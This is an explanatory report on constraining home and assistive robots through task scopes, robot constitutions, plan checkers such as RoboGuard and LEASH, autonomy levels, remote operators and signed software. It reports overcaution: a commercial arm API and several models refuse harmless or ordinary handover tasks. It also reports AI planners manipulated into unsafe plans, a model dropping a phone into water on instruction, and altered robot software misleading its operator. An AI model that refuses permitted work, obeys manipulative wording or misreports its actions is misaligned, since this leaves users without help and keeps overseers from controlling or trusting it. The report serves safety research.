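It is unclear whether this restriction still applies. In July 2026, 1X announced that NEO's new hands could pour tea from a kettle, use a screwdriver and do "virtually any task a human can do with their hands". These demonstrations do not strictly contradict Børnich, since the tea may have been cold and a screwdriver is pointed but not sharp. But the announcement does not mention the restriction, and it describes data as "the only barrier to capabilities", which would rule out any tasks that NEO could do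 but will refuse. Børnich was probably describing what NEO could do in 2025, so buyers should not treat his statement as a permanent limit.

### Putting a task scope in writing

A robot that can carry boiling water but must never do so needs a limit on the tasks it accepts. "Nothing hot" is too vague, so a maker of care-home robots might write something like the following:

| Part of the scope | Example of a limit | What the robot needs to know |
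|---|---|---|
| Tasks | May fetch drinks; may not feed anyone | What it is doing at the moment |
| Objects | Nothing above 55 °C, no open blades | Temperature and sharpness |
| Places | Never within a metre of the stove | Its own position |
| Users | Residents may ask for drinks; only staff may ask for medicines | Who is speaking |

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) divides limits on a robot's tasks into eight types, including payload, workspace, temperature and permitted objects. In one example, the robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, must use both arms for 10 to 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. None of the types covers who may give the robot orders, which matters in a home where one resident has dementia.

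The right limits also depend on the site. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that a good benchmark score does not determine what a particular robot may do in a particular place. A robot might reasonably carry hot drinks in a staff kitchen but not on a dementia ward.

Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids hand cups of coffee to frail residents. If a resident in bed asks such a robot for a cup of tea, the main danger is a scald. Water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, and sooner on thin skin. Makers can limit which tasks a robot accepts in several ways, and these methods handle the request for tea very differently.

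### A fixed library of skills

The most restrictive method lets the planning model choose only from a list of ready-made skills. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how this works with a planning model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. A developer declares each skill, such as driving to a place or moving an arm, as a "tool". The model carries out a job by calling these tools in order, and it cannot call any tool the developer has not declared.

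If the library has no skill for pouring, the robot cannot make the tea, but it can still fetch a cup that someone else has filled. How much this protects the resident depends on how narrow the skills are. A skill such as "take a lidded cup from the drinks machine to a bedside table" is fairly safe, because the maker can test that job thousands of times. A general "pick up" skill is much less safe, because the robot could also use it to pick up a cup of bleach.

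1X says that a robot with a two-finger gripper gives developers only three verbs: "pick, place, push". A robot limited to these actions can still do harm. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested arms with two-finger grippers, controlled by general-purpose AI models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 followed an instruction to drop a phone into a bowl of water.

Developers can also declare a whole movement model as one tool and send it instructions in ordinary language. The skill library then has a single entry but hardly limits the robot. Checking the inputs to each skill helps somewhat. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists a system that validates the details of a pouring command and then checks that the motion is feasible. A check like this could stop a robot from pouring 400 ml into a 250 ml cup.

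### A list of refused objects

A rule against handling hot, heavy or sharp things instead permits everything else. It would prevent the scald from the tea, but it would also leave a resident who cannot walk to the kitchen without tea.

The robot also has to recognise what it must refuse. It can weigh an object with its joints, but it usually has to judge heat and sharpness from camera images. In Jindal and colleagues' tests, models had to infer temperature from signs such as steam or frost, but hot tea under a lid may show no steam. If a robot missed 1% of hot cups and people asked it for three hot drinks a day, it would carry about eleven a year that it should have refused.

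A temperature sensor would be more reliable than a camera, and it would let the maker replace "nothing hot" with a specific temperature limit. With a limit of 55 °C, the robot could bring tea still warm enough to enjoy, and a spill would take closer to half a minute to cause a serious burn. The sensor would have to measure the surface of the liquid, because the outside of an insulated mug stays cool.

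A list of hot, heavy or sharp objects would omit many dangerous things, such as the wrong pills or a sandwich containing something the resident is allergic to.

### Written rules for the planning model

If a robot's planning model understands language, the developer can write its limits as ordinary sentences in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request from a user. Researchers call a set of such rules a robot constitution. One rule might be: "Do not hand a hot drink to someone who is lying down. Put it on a table within reach and tell them it is hot." A model that follows this rule changes its plan instead of refusing, so the person still gets the drink.

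*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) criticises an early robot constitution that its developers wrote by hand, on the grounds that nobody can write a rule for every danger in a house. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes an automatic method in which AI models generate undesirable situations and summarise rules that would counter them. The method then amends the rules to improve their results on ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's benchmark for robot safety.

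Jindal and colleagues used the second version of ASIMOV to test whether leading models of September 2025 follow written limits. In each of 164 cases, they gave the model a written limit and an image, and asked it to point to objects the robot could safely handle. A model broke the limit if it pointed to any forbidden object. The best model did so in 38.6% of cases and the worst in 75%.

The same models were much better at recognising danger in text. In written scenarios based on American hospital reports, the three best identified the likely injury about 92% of the time. Their accuracy was at most 74% when they had to judge whether a proposed action was safe. In another example, the rule was to avoid anything hot from friction. The model identified a smoking section of rope as too hot to touch, but it misread the request and gave that section as its answer.

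These models are more than a year old, and newer ones do better. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. It also halts a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes only when the area is clear. Google DeepMind has since extended ASIMOV to cover planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the new part, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for help when unsure.

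Researchers have got robots that run on language models to break their rules. In Google DeepMind's newest test of resistance to such attempts, Gemini 4 Argon kept to its rules in 99.5% of cases, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

### Checking each plan separately

Because a planning model can produce plans that break its rules, a maker can add a separate program that checks each plan before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, which does this in two stages.

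In the first stage, a second language model receives the maker's rules, a description of the robot's functions, and a map of the places and objects around it. The user's request never reaches this model, so a user cannot argue it out of the rules. It turns each general rule into a formal one about the actual scene. For the tea, "do not harm people" might become

¬hand_over(tea, resident) U check_awake(resident)

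where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robot must not hand over the tea until it has checked that the resident is awake.

In the second stage, an ordinary program compares the plan with the formal rules, one step at a time. The plan "Fetch tea, go to bedroom, hand over tea" fails because the check is missing, but would pass with the check added before the last step. If a plan fails, RoboGuard substitutes one that satisfies the rules.

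Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a plan that obeys the formal rules. The proof does not cover the first stage, where the language model must choose the right rules. If the map lists a cup without recording that it is hot, the model may not write a rule about scalding, and a plan that obeys every rule could still allow someone to be scalded.

RoboGuard was tested on a wheeled robot, in simulation and in and around an office building, using attacks that provoked the robot's planner into unsafe plans. The robot carried out 92.3% of these plans without RoboGuard and fewer than 2.5% with it, and RoboGuard did not worsen its performance on safe plans. This is a strong result, but rules about where a vehicle may drive are easier to formalise than rules about how to hand someone a drink.

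Zhu and colleagues' LEASH system relies on a fast AI model's judgement instead of formal logic. The model gives a safety score between 0 and 1 at three points, and LEASH blocks anything that scores too low. In the tea example, it would first score the request together with the current camera images. It would then score each movement the planner proposed, and might block a route that carried the cup over the resident's chest. Finally, it would pause the robot just before its hand opened and score the release. If LEASH blocks a movement or release, the planner has to find another way or give up.

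Zhu and colleagues also wrote a benchmark, RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. It tests whether a robot refuses harmful requests, plans around hazards, reacts to surprises, resists manipulation, and remembers earlier information. They ran each simulated task three times and each physical task once, and people judged the outcomes. The benchmark counts property damage and near misses as harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. A run is a "safe success" if the robot completes a safe task or stops a harmful one.

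| Planning model | Setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Simulation | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | Simulation | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Simulation | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Simulation | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
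| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Physical arm | 23.1% | 0% | 53.8% | 84.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | Physical arm | 76.9% | 38.5% | 23.1% | 53.8% |

LEASH reduced harm for every model without making any of them less useful overall. Part of the improvement came from giving the planner the same written safety policy that the checks use. In simulation, the first check blocked about half of the harmful requests, and the planner refused the rest. The checks added about four seconds to runs that already took about four minutes.

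The zeros in the table are weak evidence of safety. No harm in 13 physical runs is consistent with a true harm rate as high as 21%. For the 276 simulated runs with GPT-6 Astra, the rate could still be as high as about 1%, and those runs total only about 19 hours of operation. RoboRisk presents far more hazards per hour than a normal day does, but no plan checker is close to the roughly three million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate performance level d.

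Zhu and colleagues also let users adapt the safety policy to their surroundings, so a maker who wanted a built-in limit would have to lock at least part of the policy.

The results with people nearby are discouraging for assistive robots. With LEASH, four of the five models on the physical arm safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks, but never completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. They often did not start these two tasks, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Caution with knives is reasonable, but much of an assistive robot's job is handing things to people, and a robot that became equally cautious with cups would fail to serve drinks.

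### Leaving skills out of training, and adding caution

A maker can also leave a skill out of the movement model's training. A robot whose model has no examples of pouring will probably be bad at it, regardless of what the user says or what its cameras miss, but it could still carry a full cup to the bedroom. The maker also cannot remove only the dangerous uses of a skill, since pouring bleach takes the same movement as pouring tea.

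Leaving a task out of a robot's training is becoming a less dependable way to limit what it can do. Makers want robots to handle tasks that nobody has shown them, as 1X promised for NEO in January. Parada reports that a Google DeepMind model can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If learning a missing skill takes a similar number of examples, a software update could add it quickly, and so could an owner who altered the software. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra can already control robot arms without any training on those arms, so a maker who uses one has little say over what it has learned.

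Training can also make a model more likely to follow limits. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics model on just 200 pairs of images and written limits. In each example, the model had to list every object and label it as permitted or forbidden before answering. They then penalised the model during further training whenever it pointed to a forbidden object. The trained model broke fewer limits than any of the leading models in their comparison and pointed about as accurately as before.

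*IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of household tasks in a simulator, found that models behaved more safely but completed fewer tasks when they reasoned about safety as they worked. Their main weakness was in detecting risks, and reasoning about safety is of limited help with a risk the model has not detected. The two results may differ because pointing at objects in a still image gives a model few opportunities to be overcautious, whereas a chore with many steps gives it one at every step.

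The Dream API, a commercial service that controls robot arms, was an extreme example of overcaution in Zhu and colleagues' tests. It caused no harm in 39 simulated runs, but only 28% of them were safe successes. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it did not carry out even a harmless instruction to put down a plate. A maker who publishes a low harm rate should therefore also publish how often the robot completes its tasks.

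### Why tasks are harder to limit than forces

A 140 N force limit is the same in every room, but the danger of a task depends on the scene. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug and harmful over someone's hand. The robot's arm may move the same way in both cases. Sometimes the danger depends on a fact the robot cannot see. A resident who has trouble swallowing may need a thickened drink, and the robot can learn this only from a care plan or a person.

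Plan checkers can also miss hazards that arise while the robot carries out a step. RoboGuard can test "hand over tea" because the planner puts that step into words, but the movement model that carries it out may tilt the cup on the way without producing any text to check. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of physical AI, point out that existing AI safety methods rely heavily on language and that developers are poorly equipped to validate motor commands. LEASH can interrupt a long movement only when the gripper is about to open or the robot is about to pour, so it would not catch a cup that tips in the corridor. A safety filter on the motion could limit the tilt, but only if the robot had data showing that the cup was full.

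Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. In one RoboRisk task, the user asks the robot to move a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board, and then to put the pan in the user's hands. Both requests would be safe if the pan were cold. Once the pan is on the board it may look cold, so the robot has to remember where the pan came from. LEASH's check on individual movements can use only the last five actions, but its check on new requests also covers earlier ones.

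The stronger models failed these memory tests only twice, but both failures were serious. Gemini 4 Argon put several pills in a cup for someone who could take only one. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy one request earlier, and a home robot would need to remember an allergy for years.

Makers cannot test every sequence of steps in advance. A robot with 20 skills, 200 objects and 15 places has 60,000 possible single steps and 3.6 billion possible pairs of steps. Of the methods described here, only a fixed library of narrow skills makes these numbers manageable, but it removes most of what makes the robot general-purpose.

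### Does robot safety guard the wrong thing?

Some researchers argue that current robot safety measures protect people from collisions but leave the model's decisions largely unguarded. For example, a robot could hand a knife to a toddler while staying within every limit on force and speed. The project page for *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes robot safety research as focused, until recently, mostly on avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. Alt and colleagues say existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact.

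Figures on home accidents support this argument. More than half of preventable deaths in the United States typically happen at home, and Jindal and colleagues list the leading causes as falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. Limits on how hard a robot may hit someone would do little to prevent most of these accidents. The accidents in these figures did not involve robots, but a household robot would work among the same dangers.

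The usual reply is that physical limits bound the damage, whatever the model decides. A weak, slow robot cannot throw anyone down the stairs, and engineers can test its speed monitor far more rigorously than its judgement. Falls and blows were also the most common events in the accident records described earlier, although few of those robots were probably handling medicines or boiling water. Zhu and colleagues' tests also revealed clumsy movement, against which a plan checker offers little protection. Grok 4.7 struck the table and hit a camera, and the researchers kept GPT-6 Luna off the physical arm because it moved unpredictably.

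The reply is convincing for harm from the robot's own motion, but not for harm from the objects it handles. A 250 ml cup of tea gives off about 44,000 J as it cools from 85 °C to 43 °C, while a blow to the chest at the permitted limit transfers about 1.6 J. These numbers are not directly comparable, because heat and impact injure people in different ways, but limiting the arm's energy does not reduce the heat in the tea. A flaw in a shared model can also cause the same bad decision in every home where the same situation arises, whereas a mechanical fault such as a worn motor affects one robot.

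Makers therefore need both kinds of protection. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Where possible, a maker should replace the model's decision with a limit that a sensor or simple mechanism can enforce. For the tea, this could mean a lidded cup, a 55 °C temperature limit and a rule that the robot always puts the cup on the table. The resident would still get the tea, and a mistake by the model would do little damage.

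Tasks involving medicines are harder to limit, because a pill weighs less than a gram and the wrong one may look the same as the right one. A locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time would help, but the robot could still take the dose to the wrong person. The maker may have to require a person's approval for tasks like this.

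## Limiting how much a robot does on its own

Makers can limit a robot's autonomy separately for each task. For example, a household robot might need a person's approval to hand over a pill but not to fold towels. People therefore learn little about the robot as a whole from a label such as "autonomous" or "remote-controlled".

### From steering the hand to leaving the robot alone

Suppose a man who cannot use his arms wants a drink from the table beside him. Under direct control, he steers the robot's hand the whole way using a joystick he moves with his mouth or shoulder. Under shared control, he steers and the robot corrects his aim. A robot that needs approval for each plan tells him it will bring the blue cup to his mouth and waits for him to say yes. An unsupervised robot brings drinks through the day whether or not anyone is watching.

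Shared control often comes down to a weighted average. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, combine the two commands as

*a*_output = *α a*_robot + (1 − *α*) *a*_user

With *α* = 0 the user has full control, and with *α* = 1 the robot chooses the direction. Suppose the cup is 60° to the man's left and *α* is 0.75. If he pushes the joystick straight ahead, the hand starts moving about 46° to the left. In this system the joystick still sets the speed, so he can stop the arm at any value of *α* by letting go.

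*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a kitchen system that people operate with eye tracking and brain signals. A user can steer the robot's route, pick only a landmark for it to drive to, or choose a food or drink and leave everything else to the robot. These levels are settings, whereas a built-in limit would cap how much autonomy a user could give the robot. For example, the maker might decide that the robot may never give medicine without approval. The user could then choose to control more of what the robot does, but couldn't let it give medicine without approval.

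### A medical scale applied to three household tasks

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. Most of its examples come from surgery, and at Level 4 the supervisor is a qualified doctor. In a home, a nurse or carer would have to take that role. The table applies the levels to laundry, a cup of tea and an evening pill.

| Level | Laundry | Tea for someone in bed | Evening pill |
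|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | A person steers every movement | A person steers the cup to the table | A person steers the hand to the pill box |
| 1: robot assistance | The robot steadies the grip | The robot keeps the cup level | The robot blocks movement towards the wrong compartment |
| 2: task autonomy | A person says "load the machine" | A person says "take that cup to the bedside table" | A person says "bring me the dispenser" |
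| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot proposes two loads and waits | The robot proposes a cup and a route and waits | The robot shows the dose and waits |
| 4: high autonomy | The robot decides when to wash, and someone can step in | The robot offers tea when the resident wakes, and a carer monitors it | The robot decides what to do about a late dose, and a nurse supervises |
| 5: full autonomy | Nobody is involved | Nobody is involved | Nobody is involved |

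A maker could reasonably allow Level 4 for laundry, where most mistakes would only ruin clothes. Level 2 would suit the tea if the cup has a lid and the robot enforces a temperature limit. For the pill, the robot should probably stop at Level 3, even if it is physically able to do the rest.

The scale does not distinguish between the people who might control a robot. Level 0 covers remotely operated robots that follow "the user's command", and the user of a surgical robot is the surgeon. When a 1X employee steers NEO around a kitchen, the robot has no autonomy, but the resident is not in control either. A level number would be less informative to a care home than a description of who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions and can override the system. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends replacing the single label with four descriptions, including this one.

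### Why nobody can approve every movement

An example from Rachman and colleagues shows why approvals have to be rare. Their robot makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right. Checking each movement for three seconds would take a person 8 hours and 20 minutes a day. Because 99 of every 100 requests would be fine, most people would soon press "yes" without looking. Even someone who caught 90% of the 100 daily errors would let ten through.

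If the robot asks only before 20 consequential steps a day, and the person takes ten seconds to check each one, the checking takes just over three minutes a day. At the same error rate, one of these steps would be wrong about every five days, and a person who caught nine errors in ten would miss one about every 50 days. Missing seven errors a year is tolerable if the robot throws away the wrong newspaper, but not if it hands over the wrong pills, so a locked dispenser or a similar safeguard is still necessary. The other 9,980 movements would still produce about 100 unchecked errors a day, so limits on speed, force and the objects the robot handles have to keep those errors harmless.

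Approval is best suited to acts that nobody can undo, such as pouring, throwing something away, handing over medicine or opening the front door to a stranger. If the AI model decides which acts are irreversible, it can also get that wrong. A maker could instead tie the approval request to an event that simple software can detect, such as a dispenser unlocking or a hand opening close to a person. If nobody answers the request, the robot should not act.

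Giving approval is also harder for some users than for others. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. People who gave commands by voice or with a mouth joystick could not do so while chewing or talking. A person with advanced dementia may say yes to anything, so a carer would have to give approval instead.

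### Asking for help when the model is uncertain

A robot can also hand over control when it has low confidence in what to do. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes a simple version in which the user steers alone until the robot's confidence about what they are reaching for passes a threshold, and then the robot begins to help. A home robot could apply the same rule to a whole task and stop to ask which of two similar bottles someone wants.

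The threshold determines how often the robot interrupts people. If it asked about the least certain 1% of its 10,000 daily movements, it would ask 100 times a day. If half its errors were among those movements, 50 errors a day would remain, all in movements where the model's confidence was fairly high. Nanavati and colleagues encountered this kind of error when reflections from a user's forehead made the robot detect a face in the wrong place. A carer solved the problem by putting a cap on the user. Because a robot does not ask for help when it makes an error with high confidence, hand-over cannot replace approval for the most dangerous steps.

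The robot also has to be in a state from which a person can take over. A request for help comes too late if the robot is already tipping the kettle, so the maker should have the robot check its confidence before it picks the kettle up.

### Limits on hours, rooms and running time

Restrictions on time and place are easier to enforce, because they need only a clock and a map. A maker could bar unsupervised work near a stove, or at night when nobody is awake to notice a mistake. 1X advised against leaving NEO alone with children or pets, according to Morocco World News (2025). To turn this instruction to owners into a built-in limit, 1X would have to make the robot stop whenever it detected a child and no adult, and the limit would then depend on how well the robot recognises children.

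A cap on unsupervised running time limits how many errors a robot can make before someone checks on it. A robot that made its 10,000 movements over 16 hours would make about six errors an hour, so a two-hour cap would allow about a dozen. The cap helps most with mistakes that get worse if nobody notices them, such as a tap left running.

NEO's four-hour battery does not provide such a cap, because 1X says the robot plugs itself in when it needs power. 1X also says that each hour of running takes six minutes of quick charging, so NEO could run for nearly 22 hours a day. 1X's specifications include no limit on how long it may work unsupervised. A fixed cap would be hard on a person who lives alone and cannot get out of bed to restart the robot, so the restart would have to work by voice or from a relative's phone.

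### When the connection fails

A robot that depends on a remote person needs a safe state to enter when the connection drops. The feeding robot runs a watchdog program that checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. If the arm receives no "all clear" for half a second, it stops moving. An arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels 5 cm in that time. A humanoid walking at NEO's normal speed of 1.4 m/s would travel 70 cm and would then have to stop without falling over, so its balance controller must run on board.

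Stopping is also not enough if the robot is holding something. An operator may have taken over because the AI could not do the task, so the AI should not try to finish it alone. A better fallback is to put the object down on the nearest clear surface, move away from people and announce what has happened. 1X's specifications for NEO include Wi-Fi and 5G, which gives the robot a second connection if the home network fails, but they do not cover what it does if both are lost.

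A router failure can also cut off the user, who may lose both the tablet and the voice assistant used to control the robot. Nanavati and colleagues wired the emergency stop directly to the robot's computer and mounted it within the user's reach, a cheap precaution that any maker of assistive robots could copy.

### NEO's remote operators

1X's main way of handling tasks that NEO cannot do is a service called Scheduled Expert Mode. The owner lists difficult chores and books a time, and a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset operates the robot. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that these employees work at the company's California headquarters and can see and hear through the robot during a session. It also suggests that NEO probably cannot do a task longer than about 30 seconds on its own. Owners can decline the service, and they can pilot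 NEO themselves with a phone and a headset.

Remote operation was still central to NEO in 2026. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that operators would control the robot at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously. In late October, the Russian magazine Computerra's article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) described NEO as on sale but working under an operator in a headset. OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* adds that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. Buyers therefore cannot tell in advance how many hours a remote operator will spend on their chores.

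The owner must approve every connection by an operator and can restrict the hours, according to Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an unsigned product listing. remio's *Inside the 1X NEO Robot*, a software vendor's blog post, also reports that operators need the owner's approval, though neither source is as good as a technical document from 1X. If 1X enforces the rule in software, it is an unusual limit because it restricts the maker's own staff and the owner can lift it with a tap.

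The accounts differ on what no-go zones restrict. Road to VR describes them as areas that NEO cannot enter, while the other two describe them as areas closed to operators. The difference matters because NEO has wide-angle cameras and could see into a bedroom from the hall. To protect privacy, the software would have to black out that part of the picture as well as keep the robot out.

1X can also blur people in the operator's view. This works well for laundry but hinders care, because an operator cannot guide a sleeve over a blurred arm. Approval is also a problem in care, since a daughter who owns the robot her mother lives with can approve a session in which a stranger watches her mother. A better rule for assistive robots would require consent from the person in the room whenever that person can give it.

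### What users of assistive robots want

Engineers have often assumed that people with disabilities want a robot to do as much as possible. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, tested this assumption with a robot arm that picks up fruit on a fork. Ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, tried it in person, and eight others watched videos of an actor using it. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, how it should approach the mouth and when. Three other versions each automated one of these choices, and the researchers ran each with and without a deliberate mistake.

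Participants showed no statistically significant preference between the levels. They agreed that low autonomy took more effort than full autonomy, which they had tried earlier, but automating a single choice did not noticeably reduce the effort. On average, they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time. One participant wanted autonomy for most things but thought the robot should ask how to proceed after a failure. A failure is a simpler trigger for handing over control than a confidence score.

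The study had too few participants to show that people are indifferent to autonomy, and even the low-autonomy robot planned and carried out every movement itself. One participant, who owned a similar arm without any autonomy, estimated that steering a single piece of fruit to his mouth would take 45 minutes. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half. If a maker limited a feeding robot to direct control, it would be nearly useless to him.

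In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), ten people with spinal cord injuries used a wheelchair-mounted arm for one or two hours a week over three weeks, either manually or in an autonomous mode. Users of the autonomous mode completed tasks in similar times with much less effort, but they were not correspondingly more satisfied. The manual users also got faster with practice, which may have been satisfying in itself.

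Collier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what happens. They had 24 people from the general population steer an arm with a joystick at different values of *α*. As *α* rose, the hand took shorter paths but people felt less in control. Each participant then did eight trials with a dial that let them choose *α*. In just over half of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5, where the dial started, and in two-thirds the participant didn't touch the dial during the task. The maker's default may therefore matter as much as the range of choices, at least for new users who are busy with the task.

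It also matters who has control if the user does not. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 adults aged 18 to 34 about four imaginary versions of a household robot. Their statistical model predicts these ratings for sense of agency on a five-point scale:

| Who controls the robot | Predicted rating |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it works alone | 2.5 |
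| The maker programs it, then it works alone | 1.5 |
| A remote professional steers it | 1.4 |
| A remote professional whom the user trusts steers it | 2.6 |

According to these figures, replacing the AI with a remote operator increases users' sense of control only if they trust the operator. Preferences also changed with the risk. Participants mostly chose autonomous robots to water plants and fetch the mail, but wanted to steer the robot themselves when it fetched medicine or made a snack for a child with allergies. The participants were young people responding to descriptions, and some doubted they could steer a robot well.

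The most realistic evidence comes from Nanavati and colleagues' tests of a feeding robot. Five users and a community researcher, who had quadriplegia and had helped design the system, each ate a meal with the robot on a university campus. It picked up food in 65% to 88% of attempts. The community researcher also used it at home for five days and ate ten meals. He could pause the robot at any time, choose what it should do next, or steer it himself. The robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth on its own in only six of the ten meals, and he made up for many of its failures by steering. He changed the arm's resting position so that a single button press would bring the fork to his mouth, which the designers had not thought of.

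He called the experience "weirdly empowering", although eating took longer. But he did not want to control everything. When the researchers showed him the software's map of obstacles, he told them to automate it. He was a co-designer, so he was probably more patient than most customers would be, and researchers were present throughout.

Two works from 2026 suggest that better AI has not settled how much a robot should do on its own. *SAPS* (2026) blended a user's commands with those of a robot foundation model, and a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia preferred to steer without the blending. He was a very experienced operator, and his workload when steering was 49% below the average of the main study's participants. *Control Without Control* (2026) concludes from earlier research that people with mobility impairments do not uniformly prefer more robot autonomy, and that comfort and predictability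 affect their choice. Long-term evidence is scarce because few assistive robots have been used repeatedly in homes, as *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) points out.

These studies give little support to a single level of autonomy for every assistive robot. An upper limit on autonomy makes sense for a few dangerous steps. Within that limit, users should be able to switch levels during a task, as the man with the feeding robot did.

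### What human control buys and what it costs

A human operator supplies judgement that the model lacks. For example, an operator can see that a resident looks confused and ask whether she has already taken her pill. Some of Yang and Patel's participants also wanted a human operator when the robot fed the dog, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. The Robot Report has published an argument that the main purpose of home humanoids should be remote work, with operators miles away doing the thinking for robots in homes and eldercare facilities.

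Remote sessions also produce training data, because each one records how a person did something the robot could not. Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the company cannot improve NEO without customers' data, and that anyone who buys it in 2026 accepts this "social contract". 1X is fairly open about the arrangement, but it gives the company a reason to want remote sessions other than the customer's need for help. Someone who depends on the robot to eat or dress would also find it hard to refuse these terms.

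Human control does little to prevent collisions. Suppose video and commands take a total of 0.2 seconds to travel between the robot and the operator, who takes another 0.3 seconds to react. A hand moving at 1.06 m/s, the speed limit for a blow to the chest in the earlier example, would travel more than half a metre before it began to slow. The operator also sees the room only through cameras and can't feel what the robot touches. Road to VR attributes some of NEO's slowness and clumsiness to this. Limits on speed and force therefore have to stay active while a person is steering. The feeding robot aborts a movement towards the face if the force exceeds 1 N, about the weight of a small apple.

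Keeping a supervisor's attention is harder than keeping them connected to the robot. Yang and Patel's survey cites research on automation in general, which found that people become less aware of what a system is doing as it does more by itself. A supervisor who sees one error in a hundred requests has little to keep them alert. The man with the feeding robot had hoped to work while he ate, but found that he had to watch the arm. His carer could do the laundry during a meal, so the robot saved her time but took up some of his.

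For many disabled people, the greatest burden is having to wait for someone. A person who drops a phone beside the bed at three in the morning cannot book an operator in advance. If the robot may not pick up the phone until an employee in California is free, its owner depends on a call centre instead of a carer. A slow, light robot should be able to pick up a phone from the floor unsupervised at any hour, even if it must always ask before it touches the owner's pills.

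## Keeping a limit in place after sale

A rule that a robot must ask before touching its owner's pills protects the owner only while the rule remains in place. The owner, the maker or an intruder could remove it, and a sufficiently skilled robot might one day remove it too. How hard the rule is to remove depends on where the maker put it.

| Limit | What an owner needs to remove it | What the maker needs | What an intruder needs |
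|---|---|---|---|
| Gears, motors and body mass | New parts and a workshop | A recall | Time alone with the robot, and parts |
| Speed cap in a separate safety controller | The maker's password or a new controller | A technician's visit, or an update if the controller accepts them | Time alone with the robot, if the controller is off the network |
| Torque cap in a motor's software | A security flaw | An update | A security flaw |
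| Rule in the AI model | Sometimes only the right wording | An update | Control of the main computer |
| Approval from the maker's remote service | A way to run the robot offline | A change on its own servers | A stolen account or key |

Software limits also become easier to remove once one person finds a way past them, because that person can publish the method for every other owner to download. Changing the gears, by contrast, requires opening up each robot.

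### Signed software and secure start-up

A maker can sign its software so that the robot runs only approved versions. The maker computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit of the file. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If an owner edits the file to raise the top hand speed from 1 to 8 m/s, the signature no longer matches and the robot rejects the file.

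Secure start-up repeats the check whenever the robot powers on. A small program in read-only memory checks the loader, the loader checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the control software. Most modern phones have hardware for this, and *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes it as generally quite secure.

Humanoids seem to be well behind phones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, reports that they mostly use unsigned firmware (the low-level software in a machine's components) and weak update channels. The demonstration it cites was on an industrial robot, whose handheld control unit accepted altered software and then misled the operator about what the robot was doing.

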